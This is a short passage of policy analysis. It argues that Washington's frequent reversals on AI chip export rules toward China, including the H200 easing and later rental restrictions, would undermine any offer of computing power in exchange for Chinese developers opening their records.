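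An offer would discourage Chinese investment in substitutes only if companies expected it to last, and recent American policy gives them little reason to expect that. Washington abandoned the diffusion rule four months after issuing it and suspended the rule on subsidiaries after six weeks. In January 2026 it eased the sale of H200 chips to China, and that November it restricted the rental of similar chips. A Chinese developer that opened its records in exchange for computing power could not take the records back if the policy changed again.
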